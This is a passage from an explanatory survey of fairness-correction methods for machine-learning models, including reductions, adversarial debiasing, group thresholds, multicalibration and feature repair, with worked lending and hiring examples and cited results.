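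A fairness constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new records, especially if some groups are small. *FIFA* (2022) presents a method for training on imbalanced data and reports that combining it with the reductions method made fairness carry over better to new records.

In tests on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the reductions method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Removing most of the disparity usually reduced accuracy only slightly, although the loss was larger in Dutch census data on who held a prestigious job. The method has the advantage of requiring the protected attribute only during training. In these tests, however, the researchers gave every model that attribute as an input to make the comparison fair. The results therefore do not show how well the method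 works when the model makes predictions without the attribute, as a US employer would probably need it to.

### Decisions by lottery

The averaged model is a randomised classifier. For each applicant, it draws one of the trained models at random and uses that model's prediction. In the hiring example, two people with the same career break could get different decisions, and a rejected applicant might succeed by applying again.

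The draw also has to be separate for each person. An employer that drew one model for a whole batch of applicants would get the round 1 model a quarter of the time, and in those cases would recommend 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The rates would be equal only on average over many batches.

Randomness also makes auditing harder. If an auditor runs a paired test that changes only an applicant's sex and the prediction changes, the random draw may be the cause. The auditor would have to repeat the test many times or ask for the probability used to draw the prediction.

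A lottery among borderline candidates has some merit, since any fixed cut-off between nearly identical people is also somewhat arbitrary, but few employers would want to tell a rejected applicant that a lottery was used. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a fixed model may be preferable even if it is less accurate or slightly exceeds the limits. They therefore offer a grid search, which trains one model for each of many values of the extra costs and lets the developer choose among them. In the hiring example, the developer would have to choose between the model that favours men by 30 points and the one that favours women by 10.

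On test data, the grid search performed almost as well as the averaged model. With two groups, it has to vary only one number for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it has to vary three and six numbers respectively, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. The toolkit AIF360 includes the grid search, which works with any learner that makes yes-or-no predictions, according to *BiMi Sheets*.

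### Handling predictive parity

The reductions method can enforce only criteria that average a model's predictions over a fixed set of people. It cannot enforce predictive parity, which averages over the people the model approves, because that set changes with the model.

Averaging two models can break predictive parity even if both satisfy it. Suppose one model has a precision of 90% in both groups and approves 10 people in group A and 90 in group B. Another has a precision of 50% in both groups and approves 90 people in A and 10 in B. Choosing between them at random with equal probability gives a precision of 54% in A and 86% in B. The set of permitted models is therefore not convex, which rules out the standard methods for finding the best one.

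Celis and colleagues solved this with their meta-algorithm, which describes each criterion by a group performance function,

q_i(f) = P(E given group i and E′),

where f is the model and E and E′ are events that may depend on it. For precision, E is "would repay" and E′ is "approved". The developer then sets a ratio τ between 0 and 1 and requires

(lowest q_i) / (highest q_i) ≥ τ.

If q is the selection rate and τ is 0.8, this is the four-fifths rule.

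The algorithm can handle any q that is linear-fractional, which means that it is one weighted sum of approval probabilities divided by another. The approval probabilities must be for fixed sets of people, and each sum may include a constant. Precision qualifies because it equals

base rate × P(approved given would repay) / P(approved),

with each term calculated within the group. Selection rates and true positive rates are simpler, since they need no division.

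The ratio rule is hard to enforce because it involves division, but this is no longer a problem once the bounds are fixed numbers. Requiring a precision of at least 80% in every group is the same as requiring each group's correct approvals to be at least 0.8 times all approvals in that group. If two models meet that requirement, choosing between them at random also meets it. The algorithm therefore replaces the ratio rule with a family of easier problems with fixed bounds.

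1. Estimate from the data how likely people with given features are to have the positive outcome and to belong to each group.
2. Divide the possible values of q into overlapping intervals, the i-th running from (i − 1)ε to iε/τ, where ε is now a small margin of error.
3. For each interval, find the most accurate model that keeps every group's q inside it.
4. Keep the most accurate of these models.

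With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, there are 80 intervals, and the 41st runs from 0.40 to 0.5125. Every model that satisfies the ratio rule fits into at least one interval, and any model that fits into an interval satisfies the rule to within the margin ε. Enforcing two criteria at once would require solving 80 × 80 = 6,400 problems.

### The form of the solution

Without constraints, the most accurate model approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%. Celis and colleagues proved that the best constrained model is also a threshold rule, with a correction. For a criterion without division, it approves a person with features x if

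P(Y = 1 given x) − 0.5 + Σ λ_i ψ_i(x) > 0.

For demographic parity, ψ_i(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group i, divided by the group's share of the population. Suppose women are 40% of applicants and the multipliers are 0.05 for women and −0.05 for men. An applicant whose features suggest an 80% chance of being a woman gets a correction of 0.05 × 0.8/0.4 − 0.05 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.083, so the threshold falls to about 42%. If the features suggest a 20% chance, the threshold rises to about 54%.

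A model that does not receive applicants' sex can thus satisfy the constraint by favouring people whose other data resemble women's, which benefits some men and disadvantages some women. If the model does receive applicants' sex, the same formula sets a separate threshold for each group, 37.5% for women and about 58% for men.

This algorithm builds its model from the probabilities estimated in step 1, whereas the reductions method wraps around the developer's own learner. Its guarantees weaken as those estimates get worse. In their experiments, Celis and colleagues used Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple method that assumes features follow bell curves and are unrelated within each class.

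Their 2018 results depended heavily on the criterion and the dataset. The table gives averages over five random splits of the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, or 1 minus precision.

| Constraint | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
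| Selection rates | 77% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery rates | 83% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 44% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Constraining the false discovery rates changed almost nothing because their ratio was already 0.84 without the constraint, so this result is weak evidence that the algorithm can enforce predictive parity. Constraining both criteria reduced accuracy to 44%, below the roughly 75% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult dataset.

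The last row also shows a weakness in the ratio rule. Groups with equal false discovery rates have equal precision, but groups whose false discovery rates are similar by ratio can have very different precision. If the false discovery rates are 63% and 90%, their ratio is 0.70, but the precisions are 37% and 10%, a ratio of 0.27. In the experiment with both constraints, the ratio of precisions averaged only 0.34.

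The evidence was better on German credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, where the new algorithm's ratio of false discovery rates reached about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the best of the older methods. On COMPAS, the ratio was about 0.80 for the new algorithm and 0.98 for an older method that adjusts a trained model's predictions. Celis and colleagues blame the bell-curve assumption, which fitted the COMPAS data poorly.

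### Adversarial debiasing

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) introduced adversarial debiasing, the main alternative for neural networks. It trains two models together. The predictor learns to predict the label, and the adversary learns to infer the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Each training step adjusts the predictor to reduce its own error and increase the adversary's. If no adversary could do better than guessing, the predictions would carry no information about the group, which is what demographic parity requires. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the predictions must carry no information about the group beyond what the label gives.

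The method works with any model trained using gradients, including models that predict quantities such as income. It also avoids training a new model in every round. But an adversary may fail because it is too simple or poorly trained, in which case a stronger one could still infer the group from the predictions. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, a 2022 paper, notes that the original method substantially reduced bias in income prediction but says how far it can reduce bias remains an open question.

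In *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), explicit constraints performed slightly better than adversarial training when both were tuned to leave a gap of about 5 percentage points. On Adult, constrained training was more accurate in all ten pairs of runs, usually by about 1 point. On data about law students, the results were mostly similar, but one adversarial run reached only 72.5% accuracy, while the others reached about 90%.

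### More classes, more groups and automated choices

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as when a university admits, waitlists or rejects applicants. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the reductions method to such cases. Each record gets a weight for every class, instead of one extra penalty for a positive prediction, and the learner trains on the class with the highest weight. The groups must have equal rates in every class, so nobody has to specify which outcome is favourable. The method can also enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together.

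They compared it with ordinary logistic regression on seven datasets with three or more classes. In about 90% of comparisons, at least one version of the method improved fairness or predictive performance without worsening the other. Predictive performance dropped most on the two datasets with the most classes. One of the seven datasets tests fairness between types of wine, which is not relevant to discrimination.

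With two classes, enforcing a single criterion can make a model less fair by other measures. On Adult, the original demographic-parity version had larger gaps in true positive rates and average odds than the uncorrected model. The version that enforced both criteria reduced all the gaps, though versions specialised in one criterion reduced their own gap more. Agarwal and colleagues had already warned that the guarantees become meaningless if the combined criteria contradict one another.

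d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, leave the trade-off open and give the user a menu of models. Their method is an evolutionary search over random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each candidate specifies the settings of a forest and a share of the protected attributes to flip in the training data, for instance by recording some women as men. The search trains 50 candidates, keeps those with the best combinations of accuracy and demographic parity, varies and recombines them, and repeats this for 25 generations. Flipping half the records at random would remove any link between recorded sex and the label, and flipping all of them would reverse it.

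The improvement was often modest. On Adult, the average gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 19.1 points with an ordinary random forest to 16.4, while accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.6%. On COMPAS, the gap between the sexes fell from 17.0 to 8.8 points. Flipping sex leaves occupation, working hours and other related features unchanged, which may explain why so much of the gap remained on Adult. The search also produced more of the best trade-offs for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, than a leading method designed for such combinations. The researchers tested this on only three datasets.

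Choosing among these methods takes expertise, and Dai and colleagues use a language model for much of the work. Their system examines an uploaded dataset and suggests the protected attribute, the label, a fairness criterion and a correction method. The user can override each suggestion. The system then trains an ordinary model for comparison, applies the correction and tunes it until the remaining gap is close to the user's target.

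With five language models from 2024 and early 2025, the system usually came within a percentage point of its 5-point target. The law-student run with 72.5% accuracy did too, so a user who looked only at the fairness target would have missed the problem. The tests covered only Adult and the law-student data. Fairness researchers have used both datasets for years, and the language models' training data probably included discussion of them. The tests also measured only whether the system could reach a given target, not whether it would recommend the right fairness criterion. The choice of criterion determines whom a correction disadvantages, and users who accept the default may not realize they have made this choice.

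### Constraints on biased labels

All these methods minimise disagreement with the recorded labels, so they treat every departure from a biased decision as an error. In the hiring example, the employer hired 87.5% of the men and 50% of the women among applicants with unbroken careers. Among applicants with a career break, it hired 75% of the men and 30% of the women. If the women were as well qualified as men with the same career history, the employer wrongly rejected 27 women.

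| Model | Error judged by the records | Error judged by true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 21% | 25.5% |
| Averaged, with equal selection rates | 24.75% | 15.75% |

The fairness constraint removes more than a third of the errors when predictions are compared with true qualifications. But the developer sees only the first column, in which the constraint seems to lower accuracy by almost 4 points.

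Demographic parity helps here because it does not use the labels and because the true base rates are close, at 60% for men and 64% for women. Constraints that use the labels can disadvantage people whom the employer wrongly rejected. The round 2 model recommends all 27 wrongly rejected women, but each counts as a false positive under the recorded labels. Measured against those labels, the model's false positive rate is 71% for women and 25% for men, so a developer enforcing equalised odds would penalise the model for recommending these women.

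Demographic parity is not a safe default either. Agarwal and colleagues note that a model can satisfy it by judging one group accurately and choosing at random from the other. If the groups' true base rates differ, even a perfect model would violate it.

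## Adjusting a trained model's predictions

An organisation that buys a model from a vendor usually cannot retrain it, but can change how it uses the model's scores. It can give each group its own cut-off, or correct the scores in any subgroup where they are too high or too low. Both are forms of post-processing and work with any model that produces scores.

### A threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed adjusting decisions using only a person's score and group. A lender, for example, needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes to choose the score thresholds, but then needs only the score and group of each new applicant.

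Suppose a lender has calibrated scores for two groups of 100 applicants.

| Score | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 36 | 10 | 8 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 60%, it approves 48 of the 60 good borrowers in A (80%) but only 20 of the 40 in B (50%). Lowering B's threshold to 40% adds 12 good borrowers, which raises B's true positive rate to 80% as well and so satisfies equal opportunity.

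The lower threshold also means that 18 more people in B get loans they will default on. Applicants with a score of 40% now get a loan in B but not in A, although they are equally likely to repay.

Many pairs of thresholds give equal true positive rates, including thresholds so high that nobody gets a loan. The method therefore searches for the common rate at which the lender's errors cost the least. When scores vary continuously, the method can always match the rates exactly with one fixed threshold per group.

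### Why equalised odds can require a lottery

Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, and fixed thresholds may be unable to achieve both. The table shows the two rates at each threshold in the lending example.

| Approve scores of at least | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
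| 80% | 22.5% | 60% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 60% | 42.5% | 80% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 80% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at each threshold. Equalised odds holds only if both groups are at the same point on this graph. Here, thresholds for A and B give the same point only if the lender approves everyone or no one.

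At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate is 42.5% in A and 46.7% in B. B's scores do not separate good and bad borrowers well enough to lower its false positive rate to 42.5% without refusing more good borrowers. To equalize the false positive rates while keeping both true positive rates at 80%, the lender therefore has to make its decisions in A worse. For example, it could pick one in nine of A's applicants at random, ignore their scores and approve each with a probability of 80%. A's true positive rate would stay at 80%, and its false positive rate would rise to 8/9 × 42.5% + 1/9 × 80% = 46.7%.

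With continuous scores, the lender can confine the lottery to part of the group. Hardt and colleagues show that two thresholds per group are enough. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and draws lots for those in between.

Nobody in B gains from this lottery. Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds by arguing that it changes the lender's incentives. Under this criterion, the lender can do no better in any group than its scores allow in the group it predicts worst, so it has a reason to collect better data on that group. Until it does, it will deny loans at random to some good borrowers in A.

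### When adjustment is nearly optimal

Changing the decisions afterwards might seem a poor substitute for training a fair model. But Hardt and colleagues proved that it loses little if the scores are good enough:

loss of the adjusted model ≤ loss of the best possible equalised-odds model + 2√2 × d.

Here d measures how far the model's score is from an ideal score, the true probability of a positive label given all the features and the group. It is the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates at the same threshold, in any group. If d is 0.02, the adjustment adds at most 0.057 to the loss, or about six mistakes per 100 decisions. The same bound applies to equal opportunity.

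The theorem requires the loss to be bounded (the formula assumes a scale from 0 to 1) and the lender to know the error rates exactly, which is unrealistic for small groups. The ideal score uses the protected attribute, so a model trained without it may be far from ideal. Nobody can measure d directly, because the true probabilities are unknown.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, acknowledge that other researchers have found particular models and loss functions for which adjustment is not optimal. But in their own comparison of 11,000 models, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method.

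Even an optimal adjustment cannot take into account why the groups differ. Suppose one lending model relies on the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps only by revealing the applicant's group. Another relies on wealth, which affects repayment directly but differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two such cases in which the scores, labels and groups have identical statistics. Post-processing would make the same correction in both, although it would remove the influence of a proxy in the first and compensate for a real difference in wealth in the second.

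### Correcting scores subgroup by subgroup

Group thresholds don't change the scores, but scores can be calibrated for a group and still be unfair to people within it. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated, but members who are likely to repay cannot get loans.

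Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection, such as all those that four attributes can define. Multiaccuracy is weaker, requiring only that each subgroup's average score match its average outcome.

A model's owner can reach multicalibration with a loop.

1. Divide the people in each subgroup into categories by score.
2. For each category that is large enough, compare the average score with the share of people who had the positive outcome.
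3. If the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, shift every score in the category by that difference, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until no category exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose 1,000 past applicants had a score of 40%, and 400 of them repaid. The auditor, the part of the procedure that carries out step 2, finds that 200 of these applicants were self-employed women, 120 of whom repaid. Their repayment rate is 60%, so the loop raises their scores by 20 percentage points. Of the other 800 applicants, 280 repaid, or 35%, so their score of 40% is now too high. If the tolerance is less than 5 points, another pass lowers it to 35%.

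To score new people, the owner saves the shifts as a list of rules and applies them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. A new self-employed woman with an initial score of 40% would get 60%, and other applicants with that score would get 35%.

The loop must end because each shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, reducing the sum of the squared differences between them. If the auditor's measurements are exact, moving 200 people by 20 points reduces this sum by 200 × 0.2² = 8, and moving 800 people by 5 points reduces it by 800 × 0.05² = 2. The sum cannot start above the number of people or fall below zero, so if every shift exceeds α and affects at least a share β of the population, there can be at most 1/(α²β) shifts. For a tolerance of 10 points (α = 0.1) and categories of at least 2% of people (β = 0.02), the limit is 5,000 shifts.

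The same argument shows that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate.

### Auditing without a list of subgroups

If there are too many subgroups to check one by one, the auditor can use a learning algorithm to predict the model's errors from people's features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this search has essentially the same computational limits as the search for unfair subgroups.

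In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) tested such an auditor on a network they had trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photos to classify faces as male or female. On a test set with a more even mix of sexes and skin colours, the network misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned men. The auditor then used 855 other photos from the same collection as the test set, without labels for race or skin colour. After five rounds of correction, the error rate fell to 12.5% for dark-skinned women and from 9.9% to 3.9% overall. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same 855 photos worked better, with an error rate of 6.8% for dark-skinned women, but a customer who can see only the predictions cannot do that.

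The auditor's choices also helped to diagnose the problem. The photos it marked as most likely to be misclassified were of women of different races in the first round and of dark-skinned women in the second.

Kim and colleagues describe a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it is loose and allows the error rate in a subgroup that the auditor checks to rise to three times its original value, plus a margin. Men's error rate did rise, from 0.4% to 1.8% in this test and from 0.7% to 3.2% on another set of photos. On that second set, women's error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3%.

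### How much data the loop needs

The corrections must hold for new people, not only for those in the auditor's records. Each shift affects which categories the auditor checks next, so an auditor that keeps using the same records may start correcting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which add noise to the measurements. Using fresh data for every round would also work but require many more records.

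*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established how fast the data requirement must grow as the tolerated error, ε, shrinks. The table leaves out constants and slower-growing factors.

| Goal | Records needed grow as | Effect of halving the tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| Multicalibration, best possible method | 1/ε³ | 8 times as many |
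| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times as many |

Adding subgroups requires relatively little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. Small subgroups require more, since random samples contain few of their members. The cubic rate applies when the number of subgroups grows as the tolerance shrinks. For a small, fixed number of subgroups, the rate is the same as for ordinary calibration.

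### Does it improve a well-trained model?

Every shift lowers the squared error, so if training has already brought a flexible model close to the minimum, the auditor should find little to correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea mathematically, though its proof assumes an idealised form of training.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that recalibrates scores for the whole population without changing their order or considering groups. The table gives the calibration error in the worst-calibrated subgroup for four of their models.

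| Model and data | Uncorrected | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Language model, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, multicalibration rarely helped models that were already well calibrated, such as simple neural networks and random forests. Mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07. Multicalibration helped badly calibrated models much more, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst subgroup's error in five of six cases, although isotonic regression did better on the online comments.

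Multicalibration also used up data that could have trained the model. For a neural network on the mortgage data, holding back 40% of the training data gave the lowest worst-group error, while holding back 10% gave the best accuracy, about 2 percentage points higher than at 40%. The algorithms also needed extensive tuning to avoid overfitting, whereas isotonic regression needed none.

*MCGrad*, a newer method from Meta (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), had better results. It corrects a model's errors with decision trees that take the model's current score as an extra input, then repeats this with the corrected scores until the error on held-out data stops falling. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, but does not have to list subgroups. On 11 datasets, the method cut multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and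 1% for the original algorithm.

That comparison started from logistic regression, a simple model that cannot learn combinations of features unless someone supplies them. The trees can learn these combinations, and they improved predictions generally, so some of the gain may come from adding a stronger model. On Meta's own systems, where the starting models were already ensembles of trees, the method outperformed Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, on 24 of 27 models. But Meta measured overall predictive performance, so the result is good evidence that the method is useful and weaker evidence that it makes predictions fairer to subgroups.

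In September 2026, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved guarantees for this kind of method in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, but their bounds do not necessarily require less data than those for earlier methods. They still ask whether multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. A developer can find out for a particular model by measuring calibration in each subgroup on held-out data and trying isotonic regression before multicalibration.

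### Dependence on group data and labels

Group thresholds normally require the protected attribute when a decision is made, and US employers generally cannot use the attribute this way. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a version for models that do not receive the attribute, which uses estimates of the group and the outcome. Calibrating those estimates first produced fairer decisions. Multicalibration needs the attribute only if the subgroups are defined by it, as in the rule for self-employed women.

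Both methods also rely on the recorded labels, and multicalibration can make a fair model biased if those labels are wrong. Suppose half the applicants in a group are qualified, but past recruiters recorded only a quarter of them as qualified. If a model accurately gives the group an average score of 50%, multicalibration will lower it to 25% to match the records. It would also have found little difference to correct between Black and white patients in the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data.

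Equal-opportunity thresholds can still be correct when recruiters have overlooked some qualified applicants, provided the errors don't depend on applicants' scores. Suppose a group has 50 qualified applicants and the threshold admits 40 of them, or 80%. If recruiters overlooked half the qualified applicants regardless of score, the threshold would admit about 20 of the 25 recorded as qualified, which is still 80%. But if they overlooked all 10 below the threshold and 15 of those above it, the threshold would admit all 25 recorded as qualified. The employer would then think the threshold was too low and raise it. Equalised odds is less robust because overlooked applicants also distort the false positive rate.

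*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that correction can still help when developers have only weak labels, which give incomplete or indirect information about the outcome. Models trained on such labels started out less well calibrated, which left more room for improvement. Past prejudice is harder to correct for because employers rarely know how often it changed a decision.

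Where records are reliable, accurate scores may be fairer than equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalising error rates could understate their risk, while multicalibration would require accurate predictions for them and everyone else. Where past discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, they suggest that a lender could multicalibrate the scores and then apply a correction such as group thresholds.

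## Removing protected attributes and their proxies

Group thresholds require an organisation to know everyone's group. Many organisations would rather delete the protected attribute from the data, reasoning that a model cannot discriminate by sex if its data do not include sex. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. Ceccon and colleagues describe it as ineffective because other features still reveal the attribute. Some developers therefore also delete or alter these proxies. Whether this helps depends largely on how much the developer can trust the labels.

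### Why deleting the column fails

One proxy may be weak evidence of a person's sex, but several together can be strong evidence. If 40% of an employer's applicants are women, and three features are each somewhat more common among women than men, the probability that an applicant with all three is a woman can be well above 40%.

| Feature | Women who have it | Men who have it | Ratio | Chance that an applicant with this feature is a woman |
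|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 40% | 20% | 2 | 57% |
| Part-time work | 45% | 15% | 3 | 67% |
| Degree in education | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 63% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each feature. For an applicant with all three features, the odds of being a woman are 40/60 × 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 10, or a 91% chance. For an applicant with none of them, the chance is 20%. The calculation assumes the features are unrelated within each sex. If career breaks and part-time work usually go together, knowing both adds less information.

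A model can use this information without estimating anyone's sex. Suppose past recruiters marked every woman down by 3 points. The most accurate prediction of their scores then subtracts 3 points times the chance that the applicant is a woman, which is 2.7 points for someone with all three features and 0.6 for someone with none. An ordinary learning algorithm gets close to this by subtracting a small amount for each feature, which also lowers the predicted scores of men with career breaks.

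Real datasets have many more than three features. Ceccon and colleagues trained a simple model to infer sex from the other columns of the Adult income dataset, and it achieved an AUC of 0.93. Given a random man and a random woman, the model would correctly tell which was which 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Making each feature look the same in every group

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed testing whether the protected attribute can be inferred from the features. If it can't, no model that uses only those features can treat the groups very differently.

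The test uses the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects 40% of women, so the rule allows it to select at most 50% of men. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. At the legal limit, this guess is wrong for 40% of the women and 50% of the men, an average of 45%. A larger disparity would make the guess more accurate. So if even the best method of inferring sex from the features has an average error above 45%, no decision rule that uses those features and selects 40% of women can break the four-fifths rule. In general, the threshold is

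1/2 − β/8,

where β is the disadvantaged group's selection rate.

This test is demanding. For an employer that selects only 8% of women, the threshold is an average error of 49%, and tossing a coin gives 50%. The auditor also needs a very good method of inferring the attribute, because a better method might succeed where a poor one fails.

Feldman and colleagues then repair the features that fail.

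1. Rank everyone on a feature within their own group.
2. For each rank, find the value that each group has at that rank, and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone at that rank the median value.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" illustrates its repair method with invented SAT scores, in which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A developer can also move each score only part of the way toward its repaired value.

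| Student | Original score | Half repaired | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 2 standard deviations above the men's average | 500 | 562.5 | 625 |
| Woman, 2 standard deviations above the women's average | 750 | 687.5 | 625 |
| Woman, half a standard deviation above the women's average | 600 | 556 | 512.5 |

The repair keeps the order of people within each group but removes all information about differences between the groups. Like reweighing, it makes the same change whether or not the test was accurate. If the test understated men's ability, the change is a correction, but if the test was accurate, the man with 500 now ranks above a woman of greater ability.

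Feldman and colleagues prove that the repair hides the group when there is one feature. They repair multiple features separately, so the features may still reveal the group in combination. For example, maths and verbal scores might each have the same distribution in both groups, but people in one group tend to be good at both or neither, while people in the other tend to be good at only one. A model that uses both scores can then distinguish the groups.

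An employer has to know a new applicant's group to repair their score. Two people from different groups with the same original score can get different repaired scores, so in US hiring the repair falls under the same legal ban as group thresholds. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach resembles selection practices that have faced legal challenges. They compare it to a Texas rule that admits the top 10% of each high school's class to the University of Texas. That rule ranks students within their own school, and the school a student attends is correlated with race.

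The loss of accuracy from repair varies widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured the average of a model's accuracy on people with positive labels and its accuracy on people with negative ones. Full repair lowered this average from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German credit, which is no better than guessing. They suspect that the difference comes from the decisions recorded in the datasets. On Adult, repairing for both sex and race lowered accuracy about as much as repairing only for the attribute that caused the larger loss. All these accuracies were calculated as if the recorded labels were correct.

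### An experiment with known bias

Developers can rarely check whether removing proxies brings a model closer to the truth, because their records don't contain it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to real data. They used 1,112 applications from the 2025–26 admissions cycle of a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17.

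The researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made biased labels by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, which introduced an average gap of up to 5 points between men and women.

Next, they trained models to predict the biased scores from the application documents. A common way to do this is to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. They left out gender and other explicit demographic information, but a simple model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%.

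To measure bias, they ran a paired test. A language model produced a male and a female version of each application by changing the name, pronouns, titles and other direct signs of gender, such as membership of a fraternity or sorority. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. Isley and colleagues proved that, for an ideal model trained on the biased labels,

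bias = baseline bias + 2b × (π_male − π_female).

Here π is the probability that an application comes from a man, given its embedding. It is averaged over the male versions of the applications to get π_male and over the female versions to get π_female. The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the true scores. The formula assumes that the bias in the labels depends only on gender. If the embeddings contained no trace of gender, the difference between π_male and π_female would be 0 and the model would inherit none of the labels' bias. If they revealed gender perfectly, the difference would be 1 and the model would inherit all of it.

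The measured difference was 0.91, and the baseline was −0.64 points, a bias against men.

| Average advantage to men (b) | Gap added to the labels | Gap inherited | Total bias, including the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.55 | 3.91 |

The paired test results broadly matched these predictions. The researchers then supposed that the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b rose to 2.5, the share of women admitted fell almost to zero. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because weaker men took the places of better-qualified women.

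### When a missing feature looks like prejudice

Oddly, the baseline model favoured women even though it was trained on the true scores. The researchers think this more likely came from a feature that the embeddings failed to capture than from bias in the scores. Once they accounted for qualifications in detail, the remaining difference between men's and women's scores was only 0.17 points, small enough to be chance.

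Suppose admissions officers give 2 extra points for public service, which 60% of women and 30% of men have done. If the embeddings contain information about gender but not public service, the best available prediction gives women 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 points more than otherwise similar men. Changing a name from male to female then raises the predicted score, although no officer favoured women. Economists call this omitted variable bias.

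Amazon built a hiring model that penalised CVs containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the model learned from biased hiring decisions, but Isley and colleagues suggest that a model lacking some job-relevant feature correlated with gender could have behaved the same way. A paired test alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, and they need different repairs, since correcting the labels does nothing about a missing feature.

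### Four ways to remove gender

Isley and colleagues compared three established ways of removing gender with one of their own.

Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings until none of their numbers correlates with gender. Related methods erase concepts inside language models. If orthogonalisation removed every trace of gender, women would make up the same share of admitted students as of applicants. This outcome, called demographic parity, penalises women if they are better qualified than men on average. The researchers say a US court might also regard it as illegal gender balancing.

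Redaction removes direct signs of gender from the documents before they are embedded, for example by changing "he" to "they". Both versions of an application become the same text, so a model that uses the redacted text is certain to pass the paired test. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.3%, presumably from subtler differences in content and style. A model can therefore pass the test while still penalising women for those differences.

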